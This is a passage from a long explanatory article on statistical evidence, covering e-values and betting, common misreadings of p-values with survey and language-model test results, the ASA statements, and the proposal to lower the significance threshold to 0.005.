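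Jean Ville proved the corresponding guarantee in 1939. Suppose the bettor stops when her capital first reaches 1/α, or after T tosses if it never does. If the coin is fair, her expected capital when she stops is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that she has at least 1/α is at most α. This holds for every T, so the probability that her capital ever reaches 1/α is also at most α. A researcher can therefore check the capital after every observation and stop and reject the hypothesis when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection.

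For a point null, the reciprocal of any Bayes factor with a proper prior on the alternative is an e-process, so the Bayesian who waits for odds of 20 to 1 is protected too. Jeffreys's Bayes factor of 0.39 for the drug trial becomes an e-value of about 2.6. When the null covers a range of values, an ordinary Bayes factor is usually not an e-value, because its expectation is 1 only on average over the prior and may be higher for particular values in the null.

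### A bet on the drug trial

For normal data, the bettor can choose an effect size λ and use the likelihood ratio of λ to zero:

E = exp(λ × (sum of the observations) − nλ²σ²/2), with σ = 1.

With σ set to 1, one unit is 10 mmHg. The ten patients' average of 7.3 mmHg gives a sum of 7.27. If the bettor fixed λ = 0.5 before the trial, a bet on an effect of 5 mmHg, then

E = exp(0.5 × 7.27 − 1.25) ≈ 10.9.

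This is short of the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level, although the two-sided p-value is 0.021. She also bet only on a rise in blood pressure. If she had split her dollar between a rise and a fall of 5 mmHg, she would have 5.4 dollars.

| Effect the bettor chose (mmHg) | E-value at z = 2.3 | E-value at z = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 28 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 65 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.19 |

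The best possible bet at z = 2.3 would have been on exactly 7.3 mmHg, and even that would have paid only 14 times the stake. She can't claim that payoff, because she would have had to know the result beforehand.

She can, however, continue. If another team sees the 10.9, treats ten new patients and gets an e-value of 2, the product is 21.8, and together the two teams can reject the null. The second team may use the first result to decide whether to run its trial and how to bet, provided it chooses its bet before seeing its own data. Adding the 30 patients the boss wanted would also have done no harm.

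Researchers can multiply e-values only if the second bet is fair given everything already known. When several analyses use the same data, they can average the e-values instead. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that when the dependence between e-values is unknown, no symmetric way of combining them is usefully better than averaging. Averaging also makes the effect of searching for significance easy to see. Shafer imagines a scientist who tests 20 chemicals, betting a dollar on each at the 5% level, and gets one significant result. She has staked $20 and received $20, so her overall e-value is 1.

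### Turning p-values into e-values

Readers of published research usually have p-values, which they can convert into e-values. A function that does this for any valid p-value is called a calibrator. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) requires a calibrator to work for every null hypothesis, whatever the data look like. Vovk and Wang show that a decreasing, non-negative function is a calibrator exactly when the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1.

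The proof is short. If p is uniform under the null, the expectation of f(p) is the area under f. If small p-values are rarer than that, as they can be with counts or one-sided nulls, a decreasing f gives an even lower expectation. One calibrator is

f(p) = 1/(2√p).

The area under 1/(2√p) from 0 to 1 is √1 − √0 = 1, so the condition holds. The function 1/(2√p) is also the reciprocal of the Bayes factor 2√x in the uniform-against-Beta example, so this bettor is betting that p follows the Beta(1/2, 1) distribution. Any calibrator with an area of exactly 1 is likewise a bet on some distribution in which small p-values are more common than large ones.

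The simpler rule 1/p does not give an e-value, because the area under it is infinite. The reciprocal of −e p ln p, the formula that limits how strongly a p-value can count against the null, also fails. This reciprocal uses the Beta distribution that is most favourable once p is known, but a bet must be fixed before the result. Averaging over all the Beta distributions in that family instead gives a true e-value.

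| p-value | 1/(2√p) | Average over the family | Best of the family (not an e-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.021 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 53 |

Converting between p-values and e-values weakens the evidence. The first calibrator reaches 20 only when p falls to 0.0006. In the other direction, 1/E is always a valid p-value by Markov's inequality, and Vovk and Wang prove that no other rule improves on it. A reader who converts p = 0.021 to an e-value of 3.5 and back again ends with p = 0.29. Designing the bet for the problem is better than converting, as in the drug trial, where the directional bet gave an e-value of 10.9.

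### Choosing alpha after seeing the data

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, asks why researchers who planned a test at the 5% level and found p = 0.0037 may not announce a rejection at 1%, and what use the p-value then is to someone who follows Neyman. He replaces error rates with losses. A test at the 5% level is equivalent to one in which a false rejection incurs a loss of 20 units and the average loss under a true null must not exceed 1.

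Suppose a health authority is testing a vaccine. It can do nothing, vaccinate everyone over 60, vaccinate everyone over 40, or vaccinate the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work well enough, the three active choices cost 20, 100 and 500 units. An official with a p-value might take the most drastic action for which p times the cost is at most 1. That means acting at p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. Under a true null, the average loss is then

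0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

which is 2.6 times the permitted amount. With a longer list of possible actions, the average loss can grow without limit.

An official with an e-value can take the most drastic action whose loss is no larger than the e-value. Under the null, the e-value averages at most 1, so the average loss is also at most 1. This limit holds however the list of actions was chosen, even if someone drew it up in response to the data.

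Grünwald proves a stronger result. If we want this protection whatever decisions people later face, every rule worth using takes the most drastic action that some e-value allows. A rule based on p-values can be safe too, but the only way he knows to make it safe is to convert the p-value into an e-value first.

The result addresses Fisher's complaint that scientists can't weigh the consequences of their mistakes when they don't know how others will use their conclusions. Grünwald gives the example of a company that finds two 15-year-old studies of a medicine that each rejected "no effect" at the 5% level. Making the medicine was too expensive then, but now the company would go ahead if the evidence met a 1% standard. It can safely do so if the e-value is above 100, but it has no such guarantee if it knows only that p was below 0.01.

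E-values also avoid a problem with reporting p as an error rate, which understates the rate by half on average. A researcher who reports 1/E instead does not understate it on average. Suppose her error rate is r, meaning that she rejects a proportion r of true nulls. Since E averages at most 1 over all true nulls, it averages at most 1/r over the rejected ones. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the error rates she reports for those rejections average at least r.

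### Twenty-one criteria

In the philosophy journal *Synthese* in August 2026, Chugg and colleagues collected 21 properties that different schools want from a measure of evidence. They checked p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values against each. The table gives nine of these properties. "Personal" and "default" refer to the prior, and the last column shows what is true of every e-value.

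| Criterion | p-value | Likelihood ratio (two points) | Bayes factor, personal | Bayes factor, default | Every e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no rival hypothesis | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Limits long-run error rates | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Handles hypotheses that cover a range | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Means the same at any sample size | no | yes | yes | partly | yes |
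| Favours the truth as data accumulate | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Obeys the strict likelihood principle | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Combines results whose dependence is unknown | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Allows early results to prompt new studies | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Allows stopping at any time within a study | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Many e-values do better than the last column suggests. An e-process allows stopping within a study, but an e-value designed for a complete batch of 50 patients is undefined after only 30. Most e-values used in practice favour the true hypothesis as data accumulate, but a bettor who never bets has an e-value of 1 however much data arrive.

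Over all 21 criteria, the likelihood ratio fully meets 16, the Bayes factor with a personal prior 14, every e-value 12 and the p-value 8. By this count, the Bayes factor with a personal prior meets more criteria than e-values do, although Chugg and colleagues conclude that e-values meet the most among measures that can handle hypotheses covering a range. Their conclusion holds if the six criteria about combining, continuing and stopping count only when the measure also limits error rates, which Bayesians deny is necessary.

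They warn against using the list as a scorecard, because the criteria differ in importance and no school accepts all of them. Two of the three authors also helped to develop e-values, and some of the criteria about continuing and stopping are new or come from the literature that promotes e-values. The comparison is more useful as a guide to each measure's trade-offs. For example, the likelihood ratio has the best marks but can't test a one-sided claim.

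### The price in power

In a trial of fixed size, a test based on e-values detects fewer real effects than a standard test. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg and the trial has ten patients. An e-value test designed for exactly that effect, which rejects when the e-value reaches 20, has a power of 0.74, compared with 0.94 for the one-sided test. If it is designed for an effect of 5 mmHg instead, its power is 0.68. Grünwald calculates that a 95% interval from e-values is also at least about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one. For the drug trial, it would run from about −1.3 to 15.9 mmHg and include zero.

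Grünwald thinks the wider interval is worth accepting because it remains valid when nobody knows how the sample size was chosen. The bettor can also make up for some of the lost power by stopping early. If the drug raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg and she has bet on that effect, she will need between seven and eight patients on average to reach 20, provided she can continue as long as necessary. An ordinary test is better for a trial that must treat exactly ten patients and will not be extended, because that trial would lose power and get no benefit in return.

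Part of the loss comes with any method that allows flexibility about when to stop. A two-sided test with five planned looks at the data requires |z| of about 2.41 at each look, instead of 1.96. The two-sided e-value behind Grünwald's interval requires about 2.72 at the sample size it was designed for, and more at others, but it allows any number of unscheduled looks.

### Who chooses the bet?

Two analysts with the same data can bet differently and report different e-values, as the drug trial shows. Shafer conceded that any rule for converting p-values into bets is arbitrary, and chose 1/√p − 1. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, called that choice "most unnatural" and argued that −ln p is much better justified because it measures information. −ln p is the S-value in different units, and it is also an e-value because its expectation is 1 when p is uniform.

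As a measure of information, −ln p has a clear meaning, but as an e-value it grows very slowly as p falls. At p = 0.021 it gives 3.9, about as much as the other calibrators. It reaches 20 only at a p-value of two in a billion, whereas Shafer's rule reaches 20 at 0.0023. A researcher who wants a scale for surprise and one who wants to reject false nulls therefore have reason to choose different functions.

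When there is a definite alternative, defenders of e-values recommend the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of the payoff. Successive payoffs multiply, so it makes capital grow fastest in the long run. This bet is the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, betting on 75% makes capital grow by about 14% per toss, and it typically reaches 20 after about 23 tosses. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) extends the idea to streams of p-values, using earlier p-values to learn how to convert the next one into an e-value.

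The principle doesn't settle which e-value to use when the alternative covers many effect sizes. Chugg and colleagues admit that its extensions to such cases give quite different e-values, and that statisticians agree less about the principle than about power. They reply that users of p-values also choose a test statistic, and Bayesians a prior. That is fair, but it means a protocol has to state the bet before the data come in, just as it would state α.

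Greenland also asked what happens when the background assumptions are doubtful. In the drug trial, if σ is 15 mmHg instead of the assumed 10, the bet on 5 mmHg is no longer fair, and its expected payoff with an inert drug is 4.8 dollars for every dollar staked. A large e-value, like a small p-value, is therefore evidence only against the whole model, which includes the background assumptions as well as the null hypothesis. Being free to stop at any time doesn't protect her from this error, and the expected payoff grows the longer she continues.

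### What a small e-value means

A low e-value shows only that the bettor lost money, and she may have bet badly. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure by 4 mmHg and she has bet on 10. Her capital typically shrinks by about 10% with each patient, and after 100 patients she has about $0.00005 left, although the drug works. The data favour "no effect" over "10 mmHg", because 4 is closer to 0 than to 10, but they don't favour "no effect" over every real effect.

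Chugg and colleagues accept that e-values measure evidence against a hypothesis but only sometimes measure evidence for one. A small e-value supports the null against a particular alternative if its reciprocal is an e-value for the test with the two hypotheses swapped, and if somebody could seriously believe the alternative.

Their example of an alternative that nobody believes comes from Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev, who tested random-number generators by running the output through file-compression programs such as zip. If the bits are fair coin tosses, no program can be expected to shorten them, and each bit saved doubles the e-value. A program that shortens a string by 10 bits gives an e-value of 1,024, which is strong evidence that the bits are not random. Nobody would conclude that zip describes how the generator works. If zip fails to shorten the file, the generator may still have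 a pattern that zip was not built to find.

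## Common misreadings of p-values and how often they occur

Many people who report p-values misread them in ways that every school rejects, even though the schools disagree about how useful a correctly understood p-value is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 such misreadings. Seven common ones follow, several illustrated with the ten-patient drug trial, in which blood pressure rose by an average of 7.3 mmHg and p was 0.021.

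### Mistaking p for the probability of a hypothesis or an error

One misreading of p = 0.021 is "There is a 2.1% probability that the drug has no effect." The calculation of p assumes that the drug has no effect, so p can't also be the probability of that assumption. Jeffreys put the probability at 0.28 from the same data. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) gives a more extreme example. Suppose an HIV test detects nearly every infection and gives a false positive for one uninfected person in 10,000. If one person in 10,000 is infected, true and false positives are about equally common. A positive result then has p = 0.0001 under the hypothesis of no infection, yet the person has only about an even chance of being infected. A correct reading of the drug trial's p-value is that if the drug had no effect and the rest of the model held, 2.1% of such trials would give a result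 at least this far from zero.

*"There is a 2.1% probability that chance produced the result."* If chance alone produced the result, the null is true, so this is the same mistake in other words. *Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science* (Carlin, 2026) finds it in the report of an early trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Within six months, 4 of 55 treated patients had died, compared with 14 of 52 controls, and the report put "the probability of it occurring by chance" below one in a hundred. Read generously, this means that chance would rarely produce such a gap, which is correct. A safer wording is "If streptomycin made no difference, fewer than 1% of such trials would show a gap this large."

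*"I rejected the null, and the chance that I am wrong is 2.1%."* The rejection is either right or wrong, depending on whether the null is true. To give it a probability between 0 and 1, the researcher needs a prior or a pool of similar tests. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 36% of the rejections were false. The test's error rate is the α of 5% chosen in advance, not 2.1%. *Biostatistics*, a tutorial for clinicians, treats α and p as one quantity and defines it as the chance that a researcher is wrong to claim a difference. The researcher could correctly say, "My test rejects 5% of true nulls, and it rejected this null."

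Hubbard and Bayarri found statisticians making this mistake too, though not all their examples are fair. They criticise Jean Gibbons and John Pratt for writing that a reported p-value lets readers decide for themselves how much risk of a Type I error to tolerate, but Lehmann and Romano recommend using p-values this way.

### Mistaking p for the chance of replication

*"An identical trial has a 98% chance of being significant."* That chance depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. It is 5% if the drug has no effect, 35% if the true effect is 5 mmHg, and 63% if the true effect equals the observed 7.3 mmHg. For a result with p = 0.05, the chance is about 50% even if the true effect equals the observed one.

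Gigerenzer (2018), in *Statistical Rituals*, uses a die that lands on six twice in a row to show why 1 − p is not the chance that a result will replicate. If the die is fair, p is 1/36, or about 0.03, but nobody would expect 97% of further pairs of throws to be double sixes. A correct statement about the chance of replication has to include the assumed effect, as in "If the drug raises blood pressure by 7.3 mmHg, an identical trial has a 63% chance of reaching p < 0.05."

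### Mistakes about the size, absence and difference of effects

A p-value depends on the standard error as well as the estimated effect, so a tiny p-value does not mean that the effect is large. Greenland and colleagues compare two trials, one that finds a difference of 3 with a standard error of 1 and one that finds a difference of 12 with a standard error of 4. Both have p = 0.003, although the second estimate is four times the first. To describe the size of an effect, a researcher should report the estimate and its interval, such as "The average rise was 7.3 mmHg, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 13.5."

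*"The result was not significant, so the treatment does not work."* Carlin's example is a trial of simvastatin in which treated patients averaged 12.6 ventilator-free days and the placebo group 11.5, with p = 0.21. The report concluded that the drug "did not improve clinical outcomes". But the 95% interval for the benefit ran from −0.6 to 2.8 days, which includes the 2.6-day benefit the investigators had planned the trial to detect. The data fit a benefit of 2.2 days as well as they fit no benefit. The report could have said: "The estimated benefit was 1.1 days, and the data are compatible with a small harm or with the benefit we hoped for."

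Readers can misread a whole literature in this way. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five independent studies that each find p = 0.10 in the same direction. None is significant at the 0.05 level, but combining them with Fisher's method gives an overall p-value of 0.01.

*"The drug worked in one trial but not in the other, so the trials conflict."* Suppose both trials find a difference of 3, with standard errors of 1 and 2. Their p-values are 0.003 and 0.13, although the estimates are identical. To find out whether the trials conflict, the researcher has to test the difference between the two estimates directly. Here that difference is zero, and one trial simply measured the effect more precisely. Even when an effect is real, if two studies each have 80% power, the chance that exactly one of them is significant is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

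### What the questionnaires found

In 1986 Michael Oakes asked 70 British academic psychologists what follows from a t-test with p = 0.01. He offered six statements, all false. Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss later gave the same six to psychologists and students at six German universities, and warned them that perhaps none was correct. Gigerenzer and colleagues report the percentages who marked each statement as true:

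| Statement | British academics (70) | German statistics teachers (30) | Other German lecturers (39) | German students (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The null is absolutely disproved | 1 | 10 | 15 | 34 |
| You have found the probability of the null | 36 | 17 | 26 | 32 |
| The experimental hypothesis is absolutely proved | 6 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| You can deduce the probability of the experimental hypothesis | 66 | 33 | 33 | 59 |
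| You know the probability that rejecting is the wrong decision | 86 | 73 | 67 | 68 |
| A repeat would be significant 99% of the time | 60 | 37 | 49 | 41 |
| At least one of the six | 97 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The last row is the least informative, though people usually quote it, because someone who tossed a coin for each answer would make at least one mistake 98% of the time. The individual rows show that few academics think a test proves anything, while most think it gives them the probability of a wrong decision. *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students*, a self-published review from The Research, averaged the results of five surveys. On average, respondents misread half of the statements, no better than guessing, and professional psychologists misread 40%.

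Gigerenzer pooled studies of the replication error and found it in 20% of 115 teachers of statistics or methodology, 39% of 724 other academic psychologists and 66% of 991 students. However, 947 of the students answered a question about a confidence interval instead of a p-value. Only the 44 German students saw Oakes's statement, and 41% of them accepted it. Two of the larger surveys of academics had low response rates, 10% in Spain and 7% in Italy and Chile. If people with better training were more likely to reply, as Gigerenzer assumes, the true error rates are higher.

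*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group. In a Swedish survey, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Among 247 Australian general practitioners, 29% chose the right meaning of p = 0.05. About a third of 707 American pharmacists and pharmacy students thought statistical significance guarantees clinical importance.

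The reviewers did not pool these results because the questions differed too much and some were faulty. A few questionnaires had no correct option or had a wrong answer marked as right. Oakes's question also wrongly gives 18 degrees of freedom for two groups of 20 people, when the correct number is 38.

### Experiments at the 0.05 line

Questionnaires about definitions don't show whether misreadings affect a researcher's conclusions. Blakeley McShane and David Gal tested this by changing only the p-value in a short summary of a study. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) reproduces the questions. In one, terminal cancer patients who wrote daily about their blessings lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and those who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived 7.5 months. Participants had to say which group lived longer on average, speaking only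 of the patients in the study.

The correct answer is the first group, whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. Yet researchers were much more likely to answer correctly when p was below 0.05. Statisticians made the same mistake somewhat less often. By Lytsy and colleagues' count, the two papers included 376 and 257 authors from leading journals.

Researchers were also asked which drug gives a new patient the better chance of recovery, given a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. Many chose "cannot be determined" when p was above 0.05. McShane and colleagues defend "drug A" at every p-value, because with a flat prior the probability that A is better is 1 − p/2, or 0.87 when p is 0.26. But a follower of Neyman could defend "cannot be determined", so the answers to the question about the cancer patients are better evidence of a mistake.

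In 2024 McShane and colleagues asked twelve language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same questions, 100 times for each version. On the question about a new patient, every OpenAI model changed its answers between p = 0.049 and p = 0.051. When the cancer question did not include the reminder to speak only of the patients in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in 770 of 3,000 trials that the groups did not differ. Adding the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values to the prompt did not help. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, also changed its answers at p = 0.05 on two of the three questions.

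Models do better when the task is to recognise a false statement. Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, tested GPT-4 and two Llama 3.1 models on 26 misreadings taken from Greenland and colleagues. With a prompt that supplied context, the models rejected 97% of the statements and gave fully correct explanations for 85%. With a bare true-or-false prompt, the figures fell to 73% and 54%. Because every statement was false, a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the explanation scores are more informative. In a similar test of six set-ups, *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* found that explanations often added new fallacies even when the verdict was right.

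All the models that McShane and Weise tested are now old. Staudt (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, gave newer ones one task, which was to test whether riding a kick scooter is related to knee pain in 134 children. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the top grade for interpreting the result, and ChatGPT 5.4 received the next-highest. One task marked by one person is weak evidence. Staudt also words the alternative hypothesis as a "statistically significant relationship", which is one of the 25 misreadings because significance describes a test result, not the children.

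### Textbooks and published articles

Textbooks have taught these errors for decades. J. P. Guilford's *Fundamental Statistics in Psychology and Education* (1942), perhaps the most widely read text of its time in the field, said that a test shows whether the hypothesis is "probably correct" or "probably wrong". In 1975 Jum Nunnally wrote that significance at the 0.05 level gives odds of 95 out of 100 that a difference will hold up in future studies. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy et al., 2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89% of those that explained statistical significance did so incorrectly.

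In the best-known estimate for published articles, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (*Nature*, 2019) combined audits of 791 articles in five journals and reported that 51% wrongly took a non-significant result to mean no effect. The estimate is based on what authors wrote in their own papers, so unclear survey questions cannot explain it. But it covers only five journals, and an author who writes "no effect" may sometimes be carelessly shortening "no significant effect".

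### Poor teaching, or a question that p does not answer?

The textbooks and the teachers' own mistakes support the view that the errors come from teaching. German statistics teachers accepted an average of 1.9 of Oakes's six false statements, compared with 2.0 for other lecturers and 2.5 for students. The language models learned from human writing and treat the 0.05 threshold much as people do, which also fits this explanation.

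The other explanation is that researchers want the probability of their hypothesis and treat p as if it were that probability. All six of Oakes's statements exaggerate what a test can show, whereas people who were merely confused should sometimes understate it. Warnings also do little good. Ruma Falk and Charles Greenbaum had 53 Israeli students read an article explaining the errors and gave them "none of these" as an option, but 87% still chose a false statement.

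Gigerenzer and colleagues see a further sign of this wish in the table, where British academics and German students accepted a probability for the experimental hypothesis about twice as often as one for the null. The pattern was reversed in the Spanish survey that Gigerenzer later reviewed. Depending on the group, 51% to 68% of respondents thought they knew the probability of the null, and only 13% to 44% thought they knew the probability of the alternative.

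The two explanations fit together, since the early textbook writers themselves wanted probabilities of hypotheses and taught students to read p as one. But neither explains why someone would deny that 8.2 is more than 7.5. That looks more like a habit of ignoring any difference not labelled "significant". Gigerenzer calls routine significance testing a ritual, and thinks many researchers sincerely believe in it rather than following it only to get published. He and his colleagues propose teaching Bayes' rule alongside significance tests, so that students see which method gives the probability of a hypothesis.

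### Are confidence intervals and Bayes factors any safer?

Researchers misread confidence intervals about as often as p-values. Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018), in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, gave 362 Chinese psychology students and researchers six false statements about each. Of these participants, 99% made at least one error about p-values and 93% made at least one about intervals. The interval statements came from an earlier study in the Netherlands by Rink Hoekstra and colleagues, in which only 3% of researchers rejected all six.

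Some of those statements are debatable, such as the one that "we can be 95% confident" that the true mean lies between the two limits, which is how many textbooks put it. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that agreeing with some of the items doesn't prove misunderstanding, and that the design may have produced the result. *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* notes a reply to such criticism, which is that there is no evidence the respondents had the correct readings in mind.

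The most common misreading of an interval, that it has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, may also do less harm than reading p as the probability of no effect. In the drug trial, the first reading agrees with a Bayesian who uses a flat prior, while the second is far from Jeffreys's answer. Many researchers still misjudge replication, expecting 95% of future estimates to fall inside the present interval when the chance for an identical study is 83%.

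Confidence intervals seem to help people interpret non-significant results. Fiona Fidler found that 39% of Australian students read such a result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw an interval. Lyu and colleagues described two studies of an insomnia treatment, one with a benefit of 3.61 (p = 0.02) and the other with a benefit of 2.23 (p = 0.22). The difference between the two benefits is well within what chance could produce (p ≈ 0.6). About a third of the people who saw intervals agreed that the studies were broadly consistent, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who saw p-values.

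Confidence intervals lose this benefit if readers only check whether they include zero. Melissa Coulson and colleagues showed published researchers two results, one with an interval that included zero and one with an interval that did not. Among researchers who did not mention significance, 95% called the results similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. The researchers chose how to read the intervals, so better training may explain part of the gap.

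Researchers have tested people's understanding of Bayes factors much less, and Lytsy and colleagues did not include them in their search. *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research* (2024), by Jorge Tendeiro and colleagues, examined 167 psychology articles and found misconceptions there as well. An audit of articles can't be compared directly with a questionnaire, so nobody yet knows whether Bayes factors are easier to interpret correctly than p-values. Readers can make a similar mistake with them by treating the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, which leaves out the prior odds.

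## Keep, lower, justify or abandon the significance threshold

The 0.05 threshold survives partly because teaching and publishing reinforce each other. In 2014 the statistician George Cobb asked why so many colleges teach p = 0.05, and answered that scientists and journal editors still use it. They use it, he added, because they learned it in college. His complaint reached the board of the American Statistical Association (ASA), which had never before taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, describe how a group of experts with opposing views spent months agreeing on six principles:

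1. A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model.
2. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether p passes a threshold.
4. Researchers should report all the analyses they ran and how they chose which to present.
5. Neither a p-value nor statistical significance measures the size or importance of an effect.
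6. By itself, a p-value is not a good measure of the evidence about a model or hypothesis.

The group argued at length over one sentence that describes a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, as weak evidence. The sentence is in the explanation of the sixth principle. The group left out alternative hypotheses and power to keep the statement simple, and not everyone agreed with leaving them out.

### Which statements are official policy

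In March 2019 the association's journal, *The American Statistician*, published a special issue of 43 papers on moving beyond p < 0.05. Ronald Wasserstein, the ASA's executive director, wrote the opening editorial with Allen Schirm and Nicole Lazar. They noted that the 2016 statement had stopped just short of telling researchers to abandon "statistically significant", and now told them "don't say it and don't use it". They still wanted authors to report p-values, but as continuous quantities such as p = 0.08. They also opposed replacing the old cut-off with a new one, such as whether a confidence interval includes zero. In the same week Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blakeley McShane made a similar appeal in *Nature*. Wilke reports in *Drop Statistical Significance, Scientists Say* that more than 800 scientists and statisticians signed it.

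Many readers thought the editorial gave the ASA's own view. Retraction Watch's interview *Time to say goodbye to “statistically significant” and embrace uncertainty, say statisticians* (2019) opens with the question of why the ASA wanted to drop the phrase. Karen Kafadar, then the ASA's president, set up a task force to correct the mistake. Its 15 members included Nancy Reid and Stephen Vardeman, who had commented on Berger's papers. Amstat News' *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) reprints their conclusion that p-values and significance tests, "properly applied and interpreted", are important tools that researchers should not abandon. The task force thought thresholds were helpful "when actions are required", provided researchers set them according to the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision.

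Only the 2016 statement is official policy, because the ASA's Executive Committee approved it. The 2019 editorial gives its three authors' opinions. The 2021 document is the task force's statement, which the ASA invited its members to publicise. People who worked on the 2016 statement have disagreed about its status. Andrew Gelman, in *Thoughts on “The American Statistical Association President’s Task Force Statement”*, thought it should not count as policy, since statisticians' views differ so widely. Greenland corrected him in the comments, and the Executive Committee's approval supports Greenland. Both men also complained that the task force had reached a consensus by leaving out critics like them.

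### Lower the threshold to 0.005

*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed that fields using a threshold of 0.05 should move to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and call results between the two "suggestive". Its 72 authors include Sellke, Wagenmakers and Rouder. They first argue that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence against the null. Under reasonable alternatives, data with that p-value are about 2.5 to 3.4 times as probable under the alternative as under the null (a BF01 of 0.29 to 0.40). At 0.005, they are 14 to 26 times as probable (a BF01 of 0.04 to 0.07). The figures of 2.5 and 14 come from the −e p ln p formula.

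Prediction markets and replication results suggest that psychologists test about ten true nulls for every real effect. With those prior odds, the null is still about three times as likely as a real effect after a result at p = 0.05. After a result at exactly 0.005, a real effect is only 1.4 to 2.6 times as likely as the null, so a discovery that barely met the proposed 0.005 threshold would remain doubtful.

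Their other argument concerns the share of significant findings that are false. The earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which describe real effects, shows the benefits and drawbacks of the change. To keep 80% power at the stricter level, each study needs about 70% more participants. The last row assumes that researchers compensate by running fewer studies.

| Policy | Real effects found | False rejections | Share false |
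|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 1,000 studies | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.005, the same 1,000 studies | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.005, about 590 larger studies | 47 | 2.7 | 5% |

With the same total number of participants, researchers avoid at least nine in ten false discoveries but find about 40% fewer real effects. If they keep the original studies, 30 of the real effects fall into the "suggestive" class, together with about 40 false discoveries. Benjamin and colleagues expect the savings from not following up false discoveries to far outweigh the losses.

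*Statistical Significance Revisited* confirms with graphs that a lower α reduces the share of false findings even though power falls. But the benefit depends heavily on the proportion of true nulls, which nobody can observe directly. If half the effects tested in the example were real, only about 6% of rejections at 0.05 would be false, so lowering α would help much less.

Benjamin and colleagues agree that a stricter threshold doesn't cure selective reporting or bad measurement. They also say journals should not use 0.005 as a condition for publication. They cite two precedents for a stricter threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸ in genetics and about 3 × 10⁻⁷ in particle physics.

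### Do results below 0.005 replicate more often?

In a large psychology project that repeated published studies, about half of the original findings with p below 0.005 were significant again at 0.05, compared with 24% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, but they came from only 16 studies.

In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) counted the psychology replications again and found that 23 of 47 results with p below 0.005 had replicated, compared with 11 of 45 with p between 0.005 and 0.05. A test of the difference gives p = 0.015, which by Benjamin's own standard is only suggestive evidence for the new threshold. Researchers who adjust their analyses until p falls just below 0.05 would also produce a cluster of unreliable results there, however strong the evidence at that level would otherwise be. If so, some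 of them would aim for 0.005 under the new rule. Before anyone adopted that threshold, Lakens and colleagues wanted to know why about half the results below it had failed to replicate.

The gain also depends on the threshold for the replication. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, if each replication has the same sample size as the original, 52% of findings significant at 0.05 would be significant again at 0.05. Of findings significant at 0.005, 74% would replicate at 0.05 but only 46% at 0.005. Benjamin and colleagues limit their proposal to new discoveries, which avoids this drop but requires journals to decide what counts as new.

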